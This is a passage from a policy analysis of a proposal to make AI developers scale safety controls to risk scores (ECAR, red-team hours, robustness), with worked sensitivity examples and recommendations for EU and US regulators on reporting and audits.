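Under a reporting requirement alone, the developer still decides how large the margin should be. Mehta instead proposes requiring developers to add protection as their systems become riskier or less well tested, just as banks hold more capital against riskier assets. The proposal covers systems that developers use internally, which often include the most capable versions. Mehta says purely internal tools are largely free of formal regulation, although California's SB 53 requires summaries of the risks from internal use.

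The first of three measures, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

where C is the effective computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users that it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, with 1 representing the most autonomous or widely used system in the industry. The second measure, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, adds up the time experts have spent attacking the model:

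CRTH = Σ (h × ι × α)

where h is one evaluator's hours, ι is a weight for the evaluator's independence, and α is a weight for how much access the evaluator had. The third, the Alignment Robustness Score, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations.

A high ECAR, few red-team hours or a low robustness score would lead to stricter controls, such as more isolation from networks, slower deployment and independent audits. The requirements would also tighten across the industry when capabilities were rising quickly. One advantage of this design is that developers have a reason to test their models more thoroughly, because uncertainty leads to stricter controls. Under a simple reporting duty, a developer that has measured an input badly may only have to say so.

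The measures depend on uncertain parameters. Mehta sets the access weight at 1.0 for evaluators who can examine a model's internals and 0.2 for those who can only send it requests, but describes these weights as "illustrative placeholders". Suppose a developer's own staff spend 400 hours with full access and have an independence weight of 0.5. Outsiders spend 1,000 hours with minimal access and have an independence weight of 1. The total is 200 + 200 = 400 weighted hours. If the regulator requires 450, the developer falls short. But if the weight for minimal access were 0.25 instead of 0.2, the developer would meet the requirement exactly, and nobody yet has evidence to distinguish between the two weights.

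Reach can be a key parameter too. If a developer connects a sandboxed model to other systems and its reach rises from 0.01 to 0.2, ECAR rises 20-fold, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Mehta wants officials to recalculate ECAR whenever reach changes, and to set a minimum value of R for very capable models.

Scaling autonomy and reach to the industry's leader creates another problem. If a competitor releases a system with twice as much autonomy, the value of A for every other system could halve, and so could its ECAR, even though none of them became safer. Mehta regards the moving scale as suitable for overseeing a whole industry. For a safety margin, it has the same drawback as measuring each model against the latest one on the market, because the standard can loosen as the industry takes more risk. The tighter requirements during periods of rapid progress might offset this, but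 a fixed scale would avoid it.

Mehta has not tested the system on a real developer and proposes starting with a voluntary pilot and incident simulations. Regulators could use the pilot to measure how much the required controls change when the weights vary. If small changes in the weights often alter the controls, the measures are not ready to be used to set requirements for companies.

### What regulators could do now

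The evidence favours a narrow duty to report over a legal limit on calculated risk. Large developers would give the regulator the formula, inputs, breakpoints and results of a few prescribed stress tests for each severe risk on which they claim a safety margin. An independent reviewer would be free to change the inputs, and developers would publish the breakpoints that were safe to disclose.

In Europe, much of this might be possible without new legislation. The AI Office can already require developers to supply information needed to show compliance with the AI Act. It also chairs a group of signatories whose task is to apply the Code consistently. It could ask them to state the conditions in Measure 7.2 as numbers wherever possible, and to explain any that they state only in words. This would be compatible with Measure 3.4, which allows developers to express a risk qualitatively, because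 a developer can call a risk "moderate" and still state how short a delay would make that rating wrong.

American states could use their audit laws in a similar way. The first audits in Illinois are not due until 2028, which leaves time for guidance on what a good framework should contain. If developers included breakpoints in their frameworks, auditors would have something specific to check.

A regulator that wants a number from AI developers would have to ask for one explicitly, provide a worked example and allow enough time. After Fukushima, European regulators explicitly asked nuclear operators to look for cliff edges, but very few countries worked them out for natural hazards in the few months available, and AI developers have much less data than those operators had.
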